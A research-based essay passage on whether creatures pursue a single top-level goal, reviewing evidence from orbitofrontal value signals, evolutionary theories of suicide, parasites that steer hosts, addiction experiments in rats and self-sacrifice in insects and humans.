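If an animal compares food, water and company on one scale, its brain may contain a signal for value on that scale. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported finding something like this signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They recorded from single cells while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, and worked out the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises the findings from this line of work. The activity of some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. We would expect cells of the last kind if the brain compared options on one scale.

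Later work extended the idea. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) found signals in monkeys' brains that combined both juices of a bundle into a single quantity and fitted the indifference curves drawn from the monkeys' choices. Levy and Glimcher (2012) reviewed brain-imaging studies of humans and argued that a region at the front of the brain represents the values of very different rewards on one scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes similar evidence, including a study in which activity in part of that region tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

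Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that these data can be explained without a common currency. Experimenters infer value from choices and then look for brain activity that correlates with it, but many other things also correlate with value, such as how much attention an option attracts. Hayden and Niv proposed that an animal might learn directly what to do in each situation, without first calculating what each option is worth. People can also choose by rules of thumb that don't assign each option an overall value. For example, someone who always orders the cheapest wine makes transitive choices without weighing price against taste.

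Changing a brain region's activity is a better test of whether it helps cause choices than recording from it. Suitable electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias monkeys' choices, which *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* takes as evidence that the value signals there help cause the choices. But silencing the middle part of the region in rats did not affect similar choices, according to *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the region in other studies has given conflicting results, and that several other parts of the brain also carry value signals.

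People with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes near the midline have unstable but still transitive preferences, according to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. The study used the same test that Regenwetter and colleagues had used on gamblers and jays. The damage may have made a common scale unsteady, or the region may normally help keep preferences stable while other parts of the brain compare the options. Hayden and Niv seem right that the evidence leaves both possibilities open, though the effects of stimulation make it hard to dismiss the value signals as a by-product of choosing.

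### What consistency can establish

People and monkeys choose much more consistently than they would at random, but seldom perfectly consistently. Most of the evidence comes from choices made over a short time between similar things, such as two snacks, two juices or two sums of money. An animal could be consistent in such choices simply because its taste for each option is fairly steady.

To test for a top-level goal, an experimenter would have to compare very different outcomes. Suppose a monkey will give up at most 2 ml of juice for a minute with a companion, and at most a minute with a companion for three grapes. If it values all three on one fixed scale, it should give up at most 2 ml of juice for three grapes. If it gave up 5 ml instead, when it was no hungrier or thirstier than before, the three trades would not fit a single scale.

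Even if a monkey's choices fit one consistent ranking, that would not show that it had a top-level goal. It might want juice and company each for its own sake, like a man who trades time with friends against sleep at a fixed rate.

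## Self-destructive behaviour

A single choice can sometimes rule out a particular top-level goal, although a consistent ranking can't prove that a creature has one. Someone whose top-level goal was survival would never knowingly choose to die when she could go on living. Some people do make that choice, so survival isn't everyone's top-level goal.

A death counts against the claim that survival governs everything people do only if the person died knowingly. A motorist who takes a bend too fast may die without having chosen death, and so may a moth that flies into a flame. Someone who expects an afterlife may not think of dying as a failure to survive. But one person who understood death as the end, and could have avoided it, is enough to refute the claim.

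Suicide does not rule out the other candidates for the top-level goal. A hedonist can say that a suicidal person wants her pain to stop and can't see any other way to stop it. (She may well be wrong about that, and such crises usually pass.) A pluralist can say that she wants many things besides an end to pain, often including life itself, but that for a time the pain crowds out the rest. The claim about inclusive fitness also survives, because it isn't about what anybody wants, though suicide is awkward to explain on that view. deCatanzaro (1980), in *Human suicide*, points out that suicide works against the spread of a person's genes more directly than any other harmful behaviour.

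### Why selection has not eliminated suicide

About 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, according to figures quoted in *Choosing Death Over Survival* (Chatterjee and Rai, 2021). A good theory should explain both why suicide happens and why it is so rare.

deCatanzaro suggested four possibilities. Culture may have freed human behaviour from biology so thoroughly that the two sometimes conflict. The mechanisms that normally keep people alive may break down under new and extreme stresses. In limited circumstances, a death may have benefited surviving relatives. Or selection may fail to remove a behaviour that makes no difference to which genes survive.

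The last two ideas led to a formula for a person's remaining capacity to affect her own inclusive fitness, which Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich (2013), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide*, describe in words. In symbols it is

Ψ = ρ + Σ bₖρₖrₖ

where ρ is the number of children she can still expect to have, ρₖ is the number that relative k can still expect, rₖ is their relatedness, and bₖ is the effect of her continued life on that relative's prospects, which can be positive or negative.

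Take a grandmother who will have no more children but helps to look after two grandchildren. Suppose that each grandchild can expect to have two children, and that her help improves this by a tenth. Grandchildren have a relatedness of ¼, so Ψ = 0 + 2 × (0.1 × 2 × ¼) = 0.1. The total is positive, and selection should favour her staying alive. It becomes negative only if somebody harms her relatives' prospects by more than she could still add through children of her own. deCatanzaro's hypothesis is that the drive for self-preservation tends to weaken in such cases. (The formula counts descendants. It has no bearing on what anyone's life is worth, to herself or to her family.)

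Surveys give this some support. deCatanzaro (1995), in *Reproductive Status, Family Interactions, and Suicidal Ideation*, questioned members of the public in Ontario and several high-risk groups, and found that suicidal thoughts were especially associated with social isolation and with feeling like a burden on one's family. Brown and Brown, in *Empirical Support for an Evolutionary Model of Self-Destructive Motivation*, also found the link with perceived burden among students aged 18 to 24. It was stronger among those with poor health, unsatisfying relationships or relatively young mothers, even after allowing for depression and hopelessness. The theory predicts the result about mothers because a younger mother could still have more children. This result is the most striking, since few other theories would have led anyone to look for it. *A Kin Selection Model of Suicide Risk* reports more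 suicide attempts among people with many siblings, poor reproductive prospects and deprived backgrounds.

But these studies mostly measure how people feel about their place in the family, whereas the formula depends on their actual effect on the family, which can be very different. Aubin and colleagues note that depressed people focus on what is negative about themselves, so they are likely to overestimate how much of a burden they are. They also think that in rich countries, where welfare systems share the cost of caring for the sick, virtually no genes would benefit.

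Evidence about how suicide affects other people is more damaging to the hypothesis. *Testing the bargaining vs. inclusive fitness models of suicidal behavior* (Syme, Garfield and Hagen, 2015) draws on 474 relevant records from anthropologists' reports on 53 cultures. In 30.2 per cent of the cultures, at least one record described somebody who was a burden on others. Only 5.7 per cent had any record of a suicide that left others better off, while 39.6 per cent had records of one that left others worse off, for example through long grief. People with good prospects of having children also outnumbered those with poor prospects, by 25.9 to 15.2 per cent.

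The hypothesis had more support for older people and for societies at high latitudes, where food could be so scarce that supporting an infirm relative endangered the rest of the family. Syme and colleagues hadn't predicted the pattern with latitude, so it needs testing on other data. They also ask why selection would favour death when a person who was a burden could move away, which would relieve the family just as much and leave the person some chance of survival.

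### Suicidal behaviour as a signal of need

Most suicidal behaviour isn't fatal. Among young adults in the United States, there are 10 to 100 or more attempts for every death. Syme and her colleagues think this helps explain why the behaviour evolved. Suppose a young woman is in a situation that is ruining her life and that she can't change on her own. The people who could help are in conflict with her, and they can't tell whether her need is as great as she says. Somebody whose life is going well has too much to lose to risk dying, so taking that risk is a credible sign of desperation. On this view, the behaviour evolved because it brought help often enough to outweigh the danger, and deaths are an accidental result.

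Like deCatanzaro's hypothesis, the bargaining hypothesis is an ultimate explanation, so it doesn't imply that the person is pretending or trying to manipulate anyone. She may feel only despair. The danger is also real, whatever she intends. Syme and colleagues cite a study by Hawton and others in which people who had harmed themselves were 66 times as likely as the general population to die by suicide in the following year.

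The anthropologists' reports included at least one record of a threat to the person's prospects in 88.7 per cent of cultures, of powerlessness in 84.9 per cent, and of conflict with others in 77.4 per cent. At least one feature that the bargaining hypothesis predicts appeared in 80.6 per cent of records, compared with 22.8 per cent for the burden hypothesis.

That comparison favours the bargaining hypothesis, because the researchers looked for 12 of its features and only 5 of its rival's. They also knew which hypotheses they were testing when they classified the records. And conflict and powerlessness make people miserable, so any theory that traces suicide to misery would also predict them. A more distinctive prediction of the bargaining hypothesis is that a person's situation should improve afterwards if she survives. Only 30 of the 84 records of non-fatal behaviour mention any improvement,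 and anthropologists may have been more likely to write down cases that made a good story.

Chatterjee and Rai doubt that most deaths from self-harm are accidents. Among people who harm themselves, different factors predict later suicide and later accidental death. Past self-harm, for instance, is associated with suicide, while unemployment and illness are associated with accidents. Such different patterns would be surprising if suicides were just self-harm that unintentionally caused death.

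In *Three evolutionary theories of suicide and their irrelevance for individual suicides*, Lester searched suicide notes for the features the two hypotheses predict and rarely found them. This is good evidence that few people who kill themselves have their relatives' reproduction or a bargain in mind. It is weaker evidence against the hypotheses themselves, just as showing that a warbler doesn't know winter is coming wouldn't refute an explanation of why it migrates.

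### Pain and intelligence

The psychotherapist C. A. Soper takes a different approach, which doesn't require suicide to have ever benefited anyone's genes. *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide* (Swanepoel and Soper, 2025) starts from two adaptations, pain and intelligence. Pain, including mental pain, drives animals to do something to end it. Intelligence lets people understand, usually from their teens, that death would end their pain permanently. Anyone with both adaptations is at some risk of suicide, and that includes almost all adults.

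Swanepoel and Soper think the real puzzle is why suicide is so rare. They argue that natural selection has given people several layers of protection. Most people are fairly cheerful most of the time, stay hopeful and recover from setbacks, and many also hold beliefs that forbid suicide. Prolonged severe distress triggers emergency defences, and they suggest that these include some symptoms of mental illness. For example, a depressed person's lack of energy and difficulty in planning would make it harder to act on suicidal thoughts. They add that people with mental illness still need treatment, which should address the underlying distress as well as the symptoms.

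In support, they point out that depression is strongly associated with suicidal thoughts but only weakly with acting on them. They also argue that suicide is very hard to predict because the mind has already detected and responded to any warning sign a clinician could use. As evidence, they say at least 95 per cent of people assessed as "high risk" don't die by suicide.

That figure is less informative than it seems, because any rare event is hard to predict. A test far better than any that exists might identify 90 per cent of the people who would die by suicide within a year and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, 10 of whom would die by suicide, it would flag 9 of them and about 5,000 others. About 99.8 per cent of the people flagged would survive the year.

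Abed and St John-Smith (2025), in *Evolution and suicide*, call Soper's account the most persuasive evolutionary theory of suicide. It explains why suicide is exceedingly rare before the age of ten and absent among people with severe intellectual disabilities. But they don't accept that most common mental disorders are defences against it, for three main reasons:

- Worldwide, about 2.3 men die by suicide for every woman. If mental disorders were protective, women should have more of the severe ones, which would protect them most. In fact, severe psychotic disorders are equally common in both sexes or commoner in men.
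- Soper's theory predicts that chronic physical pain should lead to mental disorders of many kinds. People with chronic pain do have more anxiety and depression, but pain clinics have not reported more psychotic illness.
- Mild depression takes away the hopefulness that is supposed to be the main protection, while leaving energy and the ability to plan largely intact. It is hard to see how that exchange would make anybody safer.

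They also suggest that some disorders may protect people simply because visible distress brings care from others. The dispute does not undermine the core of Soper's theory, which is the part relevant here. Pain functions to protect the body, but a person in pain wants the pain to stop. Usually the same actions achieve both. In a creature that can imagine its own death, the two aims can require different actions. Similarly, plankton in a tank with a movable lamp could not rely on light to guide them to safety.

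None of the three theories includes death among the things people want for their own sake. Suicidal people may have different goals, such as getting relief, getting help or sparing their families trouble. A desire for relief fits hedonism, but it fits pluralism equally well, because every pluralist's list of basic desires includes wanting pain to stop.

### Whether other animals take their own lives

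*Suicide among animals* (Preti, 2007) reviewed four decades of research and reported that naturalists had not identified suicide in any nonhuman species in the wild, despite studying thousands of species intensively. It also noted some similarities between human suicidal behaviour and the ways animals endanger themselves, particularly in captivity.

The philosopher David Peña-Guzmán (2017) argues in *Can nonhuman animals commit suicide?* that human and animal self-destruction lie on a continuum. Many people think suicide requires free will, awareness of death or an ability to reflect on oneself, and that only humans have these. Peña-Guzmán replies that animals also suffer from negative emotions and psychological disorders, that self-destructive behaviour takes many forms, and that scientists already use animals as models in suicide research.

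In a reply titled *Animal suicide*, Preti (2018) accepts the continuity in brain function but insists that suicide requires an intention to die, or at least an expectation of dying. On this view, someone who dies because he believed he could fly has died by accident. Similarly, a deer that hurls itself against the walls of its enclosure is trying to get out. Preti dismisses as anthropomorphic fables the well-known stories of dolphins that chose to stop breathing and whales that stranded themselves on purpose.

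The philosopher John Hadley argues that an animal's place on a continuum of self-destructive behaviour doesn't show that it can kill itself intentionally. Soper and Todd Shackelford add that if other animals could escape pain by killing themselves, we would need to know what stops nearly all of them.

Preti and Hadley have the stronger argument. Peña-Guzmán shows that animals can be miserable and that miserable animals can injure themselves, but that isn't evidence that any animal has thought of its own death. The failure to find cases in the wild is only moderate evidence against animal suicide, since a naturalist who saw an animal die could rarely tell what it intended.

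If animals can't think about their own deaths, the argument against survival as the top-level goal doesn't apply to them, since they never knowingly choose death. But then survival can't be one of their represented goals, because an animal with no concept of dying has no concept of staying alive either. A rabbit without these concepts can still want to escape a fox, and want food, warmth and its burrow. The function of these wants is to keep it alive, and they usually do.

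### Parasites that steer their hosts

Some animals act in ways that get them killed because this benefits another organism. The lancet liver fluke is a flatworm that breeds in sheep and cattle. Snails eat the fluke's eggs, which leave the host in its dung. The snails later shed the young flukes in slime, which ants eat. To breed, the flukes have to get from the ant into a grazing animal, which doesn't normally eat ants.

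Most of the flukes settle in the ant's abdomen, but one attaches itself to a cluster of nerve cells in its head. When the air cools in the evening, the infected ant climbs a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there, where a sheep may swallow it. If it is still there when the day warms up, it lets go and behaves normally until the next cool evening. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023, *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*) marked infected ants in a Danish wood and found that temperature determined when they clung and when they let go. Letting go probably helps the fluke too, since an ant that hung in the midday sun might die before a sheep ate it.

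The climb has a function, but the function belongs to the fluke, so the infected ant has lost its unity of purpose.

Aubin and colleagues describe several similar cases. A tapeworm makes infected fish swim near the surface and take less notice of the birds in which it breeds. A nematode worm gives ants a swollen red abdomen and makes them sit still among red berries until a bird mistakes one for a berry and eats it. Another worm makes land-dwelling insects and related animals jump into water, where the worm completes its life cycle.

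Healthy rats strongly avoid the smell of cats, but rats infected with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that breeds only in cats, go towards it. The infected rats' other fears seem unchanged. Drugs that act against the parasite prevent this change in behaviour. Antipsychotic drugs also prevent it, which suggests that the change depends on the rat's own brain chemistry.

The fluke seems to bypass whatever the ant wants, since an ant with its jaws locked on a blade of grass isn't obviously pursuing anything. *Toxoplasma* may instead change what the rat wants. If so, the rat has its own represented goal of getting closer to the smell of cats, and pursues it as it would any other goal, although this one serves the parasite. Watching a rat walk towards a cat isn't enough to show whether it has such a goal, but a devaluation test like Adams and Dickinson's, with the smell in place of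 food, could help.

*Toxoplasma* also infects people, usually without obvious symptoms, and studies have linked it to suicide attempts and car accidents. Aubin and colleagues raise the possibility that it alters human behaviour as it alters that of rats, because big cats used to prey on our ancestors. They admit that this is speculative. Infected people may differ from others in many ways, so the link with suicide attempts doesn't show that one causes the other.

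### Addiction

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work for small electric pulses to certain parts of their brains. *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation on bar pressing for food under conditions of deprivation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) reports an experiment in which rats could press one lever for food and another for stimulation for one hour a day, their only chance to eat. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, while those with electrodes in another region, the septal area, went on eating.

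The rats that starved can't have had food or bodily balance as their top-level goal, unless the pulses misled the brain about what the body needed. Hedonists have often welcomed the result, because a rat that cared only about pleasure would behave the same way if the pulses were intensely pleasant.

An animal can work for something without enjoying it. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can judge enjoyment separately from how hard the rats will work. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein used pulses to the hypothalamus that made rats eat more. If the pulses worked by making food taste better, the rats should have shown more signs of enjoyment when sugar solution touched their tongues. They showed no more than usual, and if anything more signs of dislike. Berridge and Robinson later argued that "wanting", which draws an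 animal towards something, and "liking", which is the pleasure of having it, depend on partly separate brain systems. In their account of addiction, drugs make the wanting system over-responsive, so an addict may want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes a more extreme case. Researchers used light to activate cells in rats' brains when the rats encountered a rod that gave them a shock. Ordinary rats learn to avoid such a rod, but many of these rats kept going back to touch it. Unless the light made the shock pleasant, they were pursuing something that hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pleasure motivates everything an animal does.

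Most early drug experiments are weak evidence that a drug can become an animal's one overriding goal, because the rat was alone in a cage with a lever that delivered the drug and little else to do. In *Intense sweetness surpasses cocaine reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose on each trial between an intravenous dose of cocaine and a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine didn't reverse this preference, and most rats that had already been taking increasing amounts of the drug also chose the water.

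Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found a similar result when the alternative to a drug was company, in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*. Their rats could press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. They nearly always chose the other rat, even those that had scored highly on addiction tests modelled on the psychiatric criteria for humans. More of them chose the drug when the researchers delayed the company or gave them a shock for choosing it.

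For most of these rats, the drug was one goal among several, and whether they chose it depended on what else was available and how soon. Both a pluralist and a hedonist would expect this, since the hedonist can say that company was more pleasant than heroin until it came with a delay or a shock. The experiments are mainly evidence against the idea that drugs override all other goals. They don't show that addiction is easy to cure, because people can't usually get company or anything else they value by pressing a lever, and a few of the rats did prefer the drug.

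Habit may also play a part. In *Shift from goal-directed to habitual cocaine seeking after prolonged experience in rats*, Zapata, Minney and Shippenberg (2010) trained rats to press one lever to gain access to a second, which delivered cocaine. They then let the rats learn that the second lever no longer delivered it. Rats with little training pressed the first lever less, while rats with long training kept pressing it. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum, the same region as in the experiment with chocolate and vanilla drinks, made the long-trained rats sensitive to the change again.

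Hogarth (2020) argues in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* that habit explains little of human addiction. People who need a drug often have to find money, track down a dealer and avoid the police, which they could not do with fixed responses to situations. Their behaviour looks much more like the pursuit of a strong goal that becomes stronger when they are unhappy. Many of them also want to stop, and take steps to make stopping easier, like Ainslie's drinker who pours away the whisky in the morning. These people have conflicting goals, and the one they act on can change within hours.

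### Harm that people do not know they are causing

People sometimes keep doing something that hurts them because they haven't realised that it is the cause. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied this with a computer game in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*. Players earned points by clicking on two planets. Clicking on one sometimes brought a pirate ship, which then stole points, and clicking on the other sometimes brought a harmless ship, so it made sense to click only on the second planet.

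The players fell into two fairly distinct groups. Some soon avoided the planet that brought the pirates, and others kept clicking on it and losing points. Both groups knew that the pirate ship led to losses, but the second group hadn't worked out that their own clicks brought it. The groups liked the rewards equally and disliked the losses equally, so an observer would have been wrong to infer from the clicks that the second group cared more about winning points or minded losing them less. Differences in impulsiveness and anxiety didn't explain the result either.

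In Dickinson's terms, the second group met the desire criterion, but their beliefs about the action were wrong. They had the same goal as everyone else but failed to achieve it.

If a false belief is the whole explanation, correcting it should change the behaviour. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues tested this in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023) by telling players which planet brought the pirates. Many players who had been losing points changed their behaviour immediately. Others carried on, and more did so when the pirates seldom appeared. A false belief explains the first group's behaviour well. The others may not have trusted the information, or may not have used it, and their clicks alone don't show which.

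This is a game with points, and somebody who stays in a damaging job or keeps drinking usually has at least some idea of the harm. But many real harms are rare, delayed or hard to trace to a single action, and people should find it hardest to learn that they are causing harms like these.

The table gives the explanation that best fits each case. Several cases need more than one.

| Case | Best explanation | Main reason |
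|---|---|---|
| A person who takes her own life | Another goal, often in conflict with the wish to live | She wants relief from pain and sees no other way to get it |
| A deer that injures itself against the walls of its enclosure | Another goal, and probably a false belief | It is trying to escape, and the walls don't give way |
| Rats that starve while working for brain stimulation | Another goal | They choose stimulation during their only chance to eat, though they may not enjoy it |
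| A drinker who pours away the whisky in the morning and buys more at night | Conflict | She acts on each goal at different times |
| Rats that keep seeking cocaine after long training, when it is no longer available | Habit | The value of the outcome matters again when researchers silence one brain region |
| Players who click on the planet that brings pirates, and stop when told | False belief | They dislike losing points as much as other players do |
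| Players who carry on after being told | Unclear: habit, distrust or another goal | Information alone doesn't change what they do |
| An ant that clings to a blade of grass on cool evenings | Outside control | The behaviour helps the fluke to reach a sheep |
| An infected rat that approaches the smell of a cat | Outside control, possibly by way of a new goal | The parasite needs to reach a cat, and the rat's other fears are unchanged |

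## Self-sacrificing behaviour

A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies of the injury, and a soldier who goes back under fire for a wounded comrade may well die too. Biologists call an act altruistic if it reduces the number of offspring the actor can expect to have and increases another organism's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* contrasts this with ordinary speech, in which an act is altruistic only if the person meant to help. The bee's sting is altruistic in the biological sense whether or not the bee intends to help.

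### Hamilton's rule

We might expect natural selection to remove any gene that makes its carriers die for others. In 1964 Hamilton showed when it won't. Relatives often carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its carrier help them, even at the carrier's expense. Selection favours the help when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, is the probability that the two share a gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins.

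Suppose a bird that could expect to raise four more chicks dies driving a hawk away from its sister's nest. Since c is 4 and r is ½, selection favours the sacrifice only if the sister raises more than eight extra chicks as a result. Many nests don't hold that many, so an animal that can breed should rarely make such a sacrifice.

A worker bee normally has no offspring, so on the simplest count c is 0 and any benefit to her relatives is enough. This is a little too generous, because a dead worker can't work. Suppose that the rest of her working life would allow the colony to raise 0.01 more young queens, while her sting, by helping to drive off a bear, allows it to raise 0.05 more. Both effects fall on the same relatives, so r appears on both sides and cancels out:

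r × 0.05 > r × 0.01

A worker bee should sting if stinging would help the colony more than the rest of her working life would, and in a colony of thousands, one worker's remaining labour adds very little.

*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* tests the rule on birds that help to feed another pair's chicks. Helping reduced the helper's own chance of survival by 23 percentage points, a cost of 0.029 in units that allow for relatedness. The average brood had 8.9 chicks, of which 53 per cent were male, and the researchers counted only males. A helper raised each chick's chance of joining the breeding population by 0.062, and its average relatedness to the chicks was 0.16. The benefit was therefore

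8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 × 0.16 ≈ 0.047

Helping the chicks' father survive added about 0.001. The total is well above the cost, so the rule correctly implies that selection should favour helping.

Biologists still argue over how general Hamilton's rule is, because a behaviour's effects on reproduction can't always simply be added together. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of rules for the many ways an animal's reproduction can depend on its own behaviour and that of others. But *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* points out that this framework describes the effects of selection without predicting them. The simple version of the rule works well enough for sterile insects.

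### Insects that die for the colony

The honeybee's sting has barbs that lock into a mammal's skin. When the bee pulls away, the sting and its venom glands tear out of her body. They can keep pumping venom for up to a minute, and release a scent that attracts other workers. Shorter and Rueppell (2012), in *A review on self-destructive defense behaviors in social insects*, report that half of the bees that sting die within 18 hours, but they may keep biting and chasing the intruder before they die.

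In some carpenter ants, a small worker can wrap herself around an enemy and contract her abdomen until her body wall splits, covering the enemy in a sticky, corrosive fluid. Workers do this even in single combat far from the nest. Raising a small worker takes less food than raising a larger worker of a rival species, so the colony gains when one of its small workers dies killing one of these rivals.

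*Forelius pusillus*, a tropical ant, hides its nest entrance every evening. One to eight workers stay outside, kick sand over the hole for up to 50 minutes, and have disappeared by morning.

Heinze and Walter (2010), in *Moribund Ants Leave Their Nests to Die in Social Isolation*, infected workers of a small European ant with a deadly fungus. According to Shorter and Rueppell, 74 per cent died within ten days, and about 70 per cent of those had left the nest to die alone. Leaving could protect their nestmates from infection, but the fungus might also have been controlling the ants' behaviour, as the liver fluke does. Heinze and Walter therefore shortened the lives of other workers with carbon dioxide, so that no parasite was involved. These ants also left the nest hours or days before they died, as did ants dying of natural causes.

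Poisoned ant workers that left the nest died sooner than poisoned workers the experimenters kept inside, so the ants weren't leaving to save themselves. But Chapuisat points out in *Social Evolution* that nobody has yet shown that the behaviour evolved to prevent disease. Dying ants might also leave to spare the colony's food.

Giehr and Heinze (2018), in *Queens stay, workers leave*, found that all 158 fatally infected workers of a related species left the nest, while the six dying queens stayed inside. The researchers had expected egg-laying workers to stay too, because they had offspring of their own to lose, but these workers left like the others. A worker about to die has few eggs left to lay, so their leaving doesn't contradict Hamilton's rule. The queens may have stayed because they had a better chance of recovering, or because established queens no longer leave the nest for any reason.

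Ant pupae, which can't walk, may sacrifice themselves when infected. *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues, 2025) found that infected worker pupae change their scent, which leads adult workers to unpack them from their cocoons and destroy them. When the researchers put the scent on healthy pupae, workers unpacked more of those too. Infected worker pupae changed their scent only when adult workers were nearby. Infected queen pupae didn't change theirs, apparently because they could control the infection.

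All this is good evidence that insects behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Workers sacrifice themselves but queens seldom do, and older bees sting more readily than younger ones. These insects do not behave as if their goal were survival, since a barbed sting and an abdomen that splits both work by killing the insect that uses them.

Hamilton's rule doesn't require the insect to want anything, including the spread of its genes. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve among robots with inherited "genomes", though nobody thinks the robots cared about their relatives. An animal doesn't need to recognise its kin either. Many birds feed any chick in their nest, which is usually their own but is sometimes a cuckoo.

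The ants poisoned with carbon dioxide had no fungus to spread, but still left the nest. They seem to respond to something about dying, whatever the cause, much as plankton respond to light whether or not predators are present. Some insects may still have more modest represented goals, as a bee might if it wants a bear to go away. But Shorter and Rueppell note that researchers know little about what makes an insect switch to self-destruction, so there is currently no good evidence either way.

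### Dying for a group

Hamilton's rule doesn't easily explain the soldier. If he and his comrade are no more closely related than two random members of the population, r is 0 and the rule doesn't favour the sacrifice, however much the comrade benefits. Darwin noted in 1871 that a man ready to die for his companions would often leave no children, but he suggested that tribes with many such men would defeat other tribes. Later biologists doubted this explanation, because selfish members of a tribe would benefit from the heroes' deaths and have more children than the heroes.

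Psychologists have looked instead for what motivates the individual. William Swann and his colleagues proposed identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group in which a person's own identity stays strong. *What Sustains Wars* describes one common measure, a set of pictures showing a small circle labelled "Me" and a larger one for the group. People choose the picture that best shows their relationship with the group, and those who choose the one with "Me" entirely inside the larger circle count as fused. Researchers then ask participants how willing they would be to fight, kill or die for the group.

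*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* suggests that fusion comes from sharing painful experiences. Its mathematical model shows that costly help for a group can evolve if individuals help those who have shared their past experiences. The researchers also surveyed military veterans, members of college fraternities and sororities, football fans, martial artists and twins. Shared pain was associated with stronger fusion, which was associated with greater willingness to fight and die. In 2018 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse built these ideas into a general theory that people are most likely to die for a group if they are fused with it and it is under threat. The title of a later paper, *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, indicates that the bond may not be permanent.

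The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues put more weight on values. They use the term "devoted actors" for people who are fused with a group and share its sacred values, which they refuse to trade for material benefits. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* compares about 210 prisoners. The convicted jihadists said they would make greater sacrifices for Muslims as a group, and for their religion, than other prisoners said they would make for their own groups and values. They were also the only prisoners who said they would sacrifice more for the value than for the group. When researchers asked what had bound them to the group, only shared values clearly predicted how fused they were, while shared suffering did not. This fits poorly with the theory that fusion comes from shared suffering, though convicted jihadists may have reasons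 to emphasise faith in their answers.

In another study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters in Barcelona of a group linked to Al Qaeda rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values while their brains were scanned. Several areas that earlier research had linked to weighing the downsides of a choice were less active for sacred values than for other values. Each of these areas does many things, so the result is only suggestive. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that such studies chose people for their extreme views, so their results are hard to apply to other people.

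Taken literally, a sacred value doesn't fit the reward hypothesis. If someone wouldn't accept the slightest risk to a holy site for any sum of money, no gamble that risks the site is exactly as good to her as leaving it safe, so her preferences break the continuity condition. Real people are probably less strict. They may refuse to discuss a price but still accept small risks to the site without thinking about them.

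The main objection to this research is that saying you would die for a group is very different from dying for it. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* found that over 70 per cent of the demonstrators it surveyed were fused with their side of the campaign, compared with 41 per cent of people in Swann's original study. The fused activists were more willing to give their lives for a fellow member, but only hypothetically, and people can express loyalty on a questionnaire without risking anything. Someone who feels strongly about a campaign may choose both the most overlapping circles and the most extreme answers to express that loyalty.

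Some of the evidence comes closer to actual behaviour. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* notes that research has linked fusion to joining revolutionary battalions as well as to answers about imaginary dilemmas. The convicted jihadists had also done more than answer survey questions. But researchers can't survey people who died, and if they measure fusion after people have fought, they can't easily tell whether fusion led them to fight or resulted from fighting.

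So these studies are only moderate evidence about why people sacrifice themselves. We know without questionnaires that some people do, because soldiers, martyrs and rescuers have knowingly died for others throughout recorded history. It is harder to tell whether they did it for the sake of those people.

### Whether sacrifice is secretly selfish

Batson and Shaw (1991) consider cases such as a man who gives up his place in a rescue craft. He may have acted to avoid guilt and shame, to win admiration, or to gain a reward in an afterlife. He may also have misjudged the danger and not expected to die.

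Psychological egoism generalises such explanations. In its usual form, it is the view that all our terminal goals concern our own interests, so hedonism is one version of it. Altruism, in this debate, is the view that people sometimes have another person's well-being as a terminal goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, both could be false, since a person might help others because they want to do their duty or obey God for its own sake.

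The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson showed that evolution doesn't settle the matter in favour of egoism, although some writers have thought it does. Selection could easily favour parents who want their children to do well for its own sake. Such parents would be altruists in the psychological sense but not in the biological sense, because helping their children would increase their own reproductive success.

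Batson started from the finding that people who feel empathy for someone in trouble are more likely to help. A psychological egoist can explain this by saying that people help to stop the distress they feel when they watch someone suffer. If so, they should be just as willing to walk away when they can.

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, female students watched what they thought was live television of a woman called Elaine trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random. Elaine was working with the experimenters, and the film was a recording. After two trials, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student if she would take Elaine's place.

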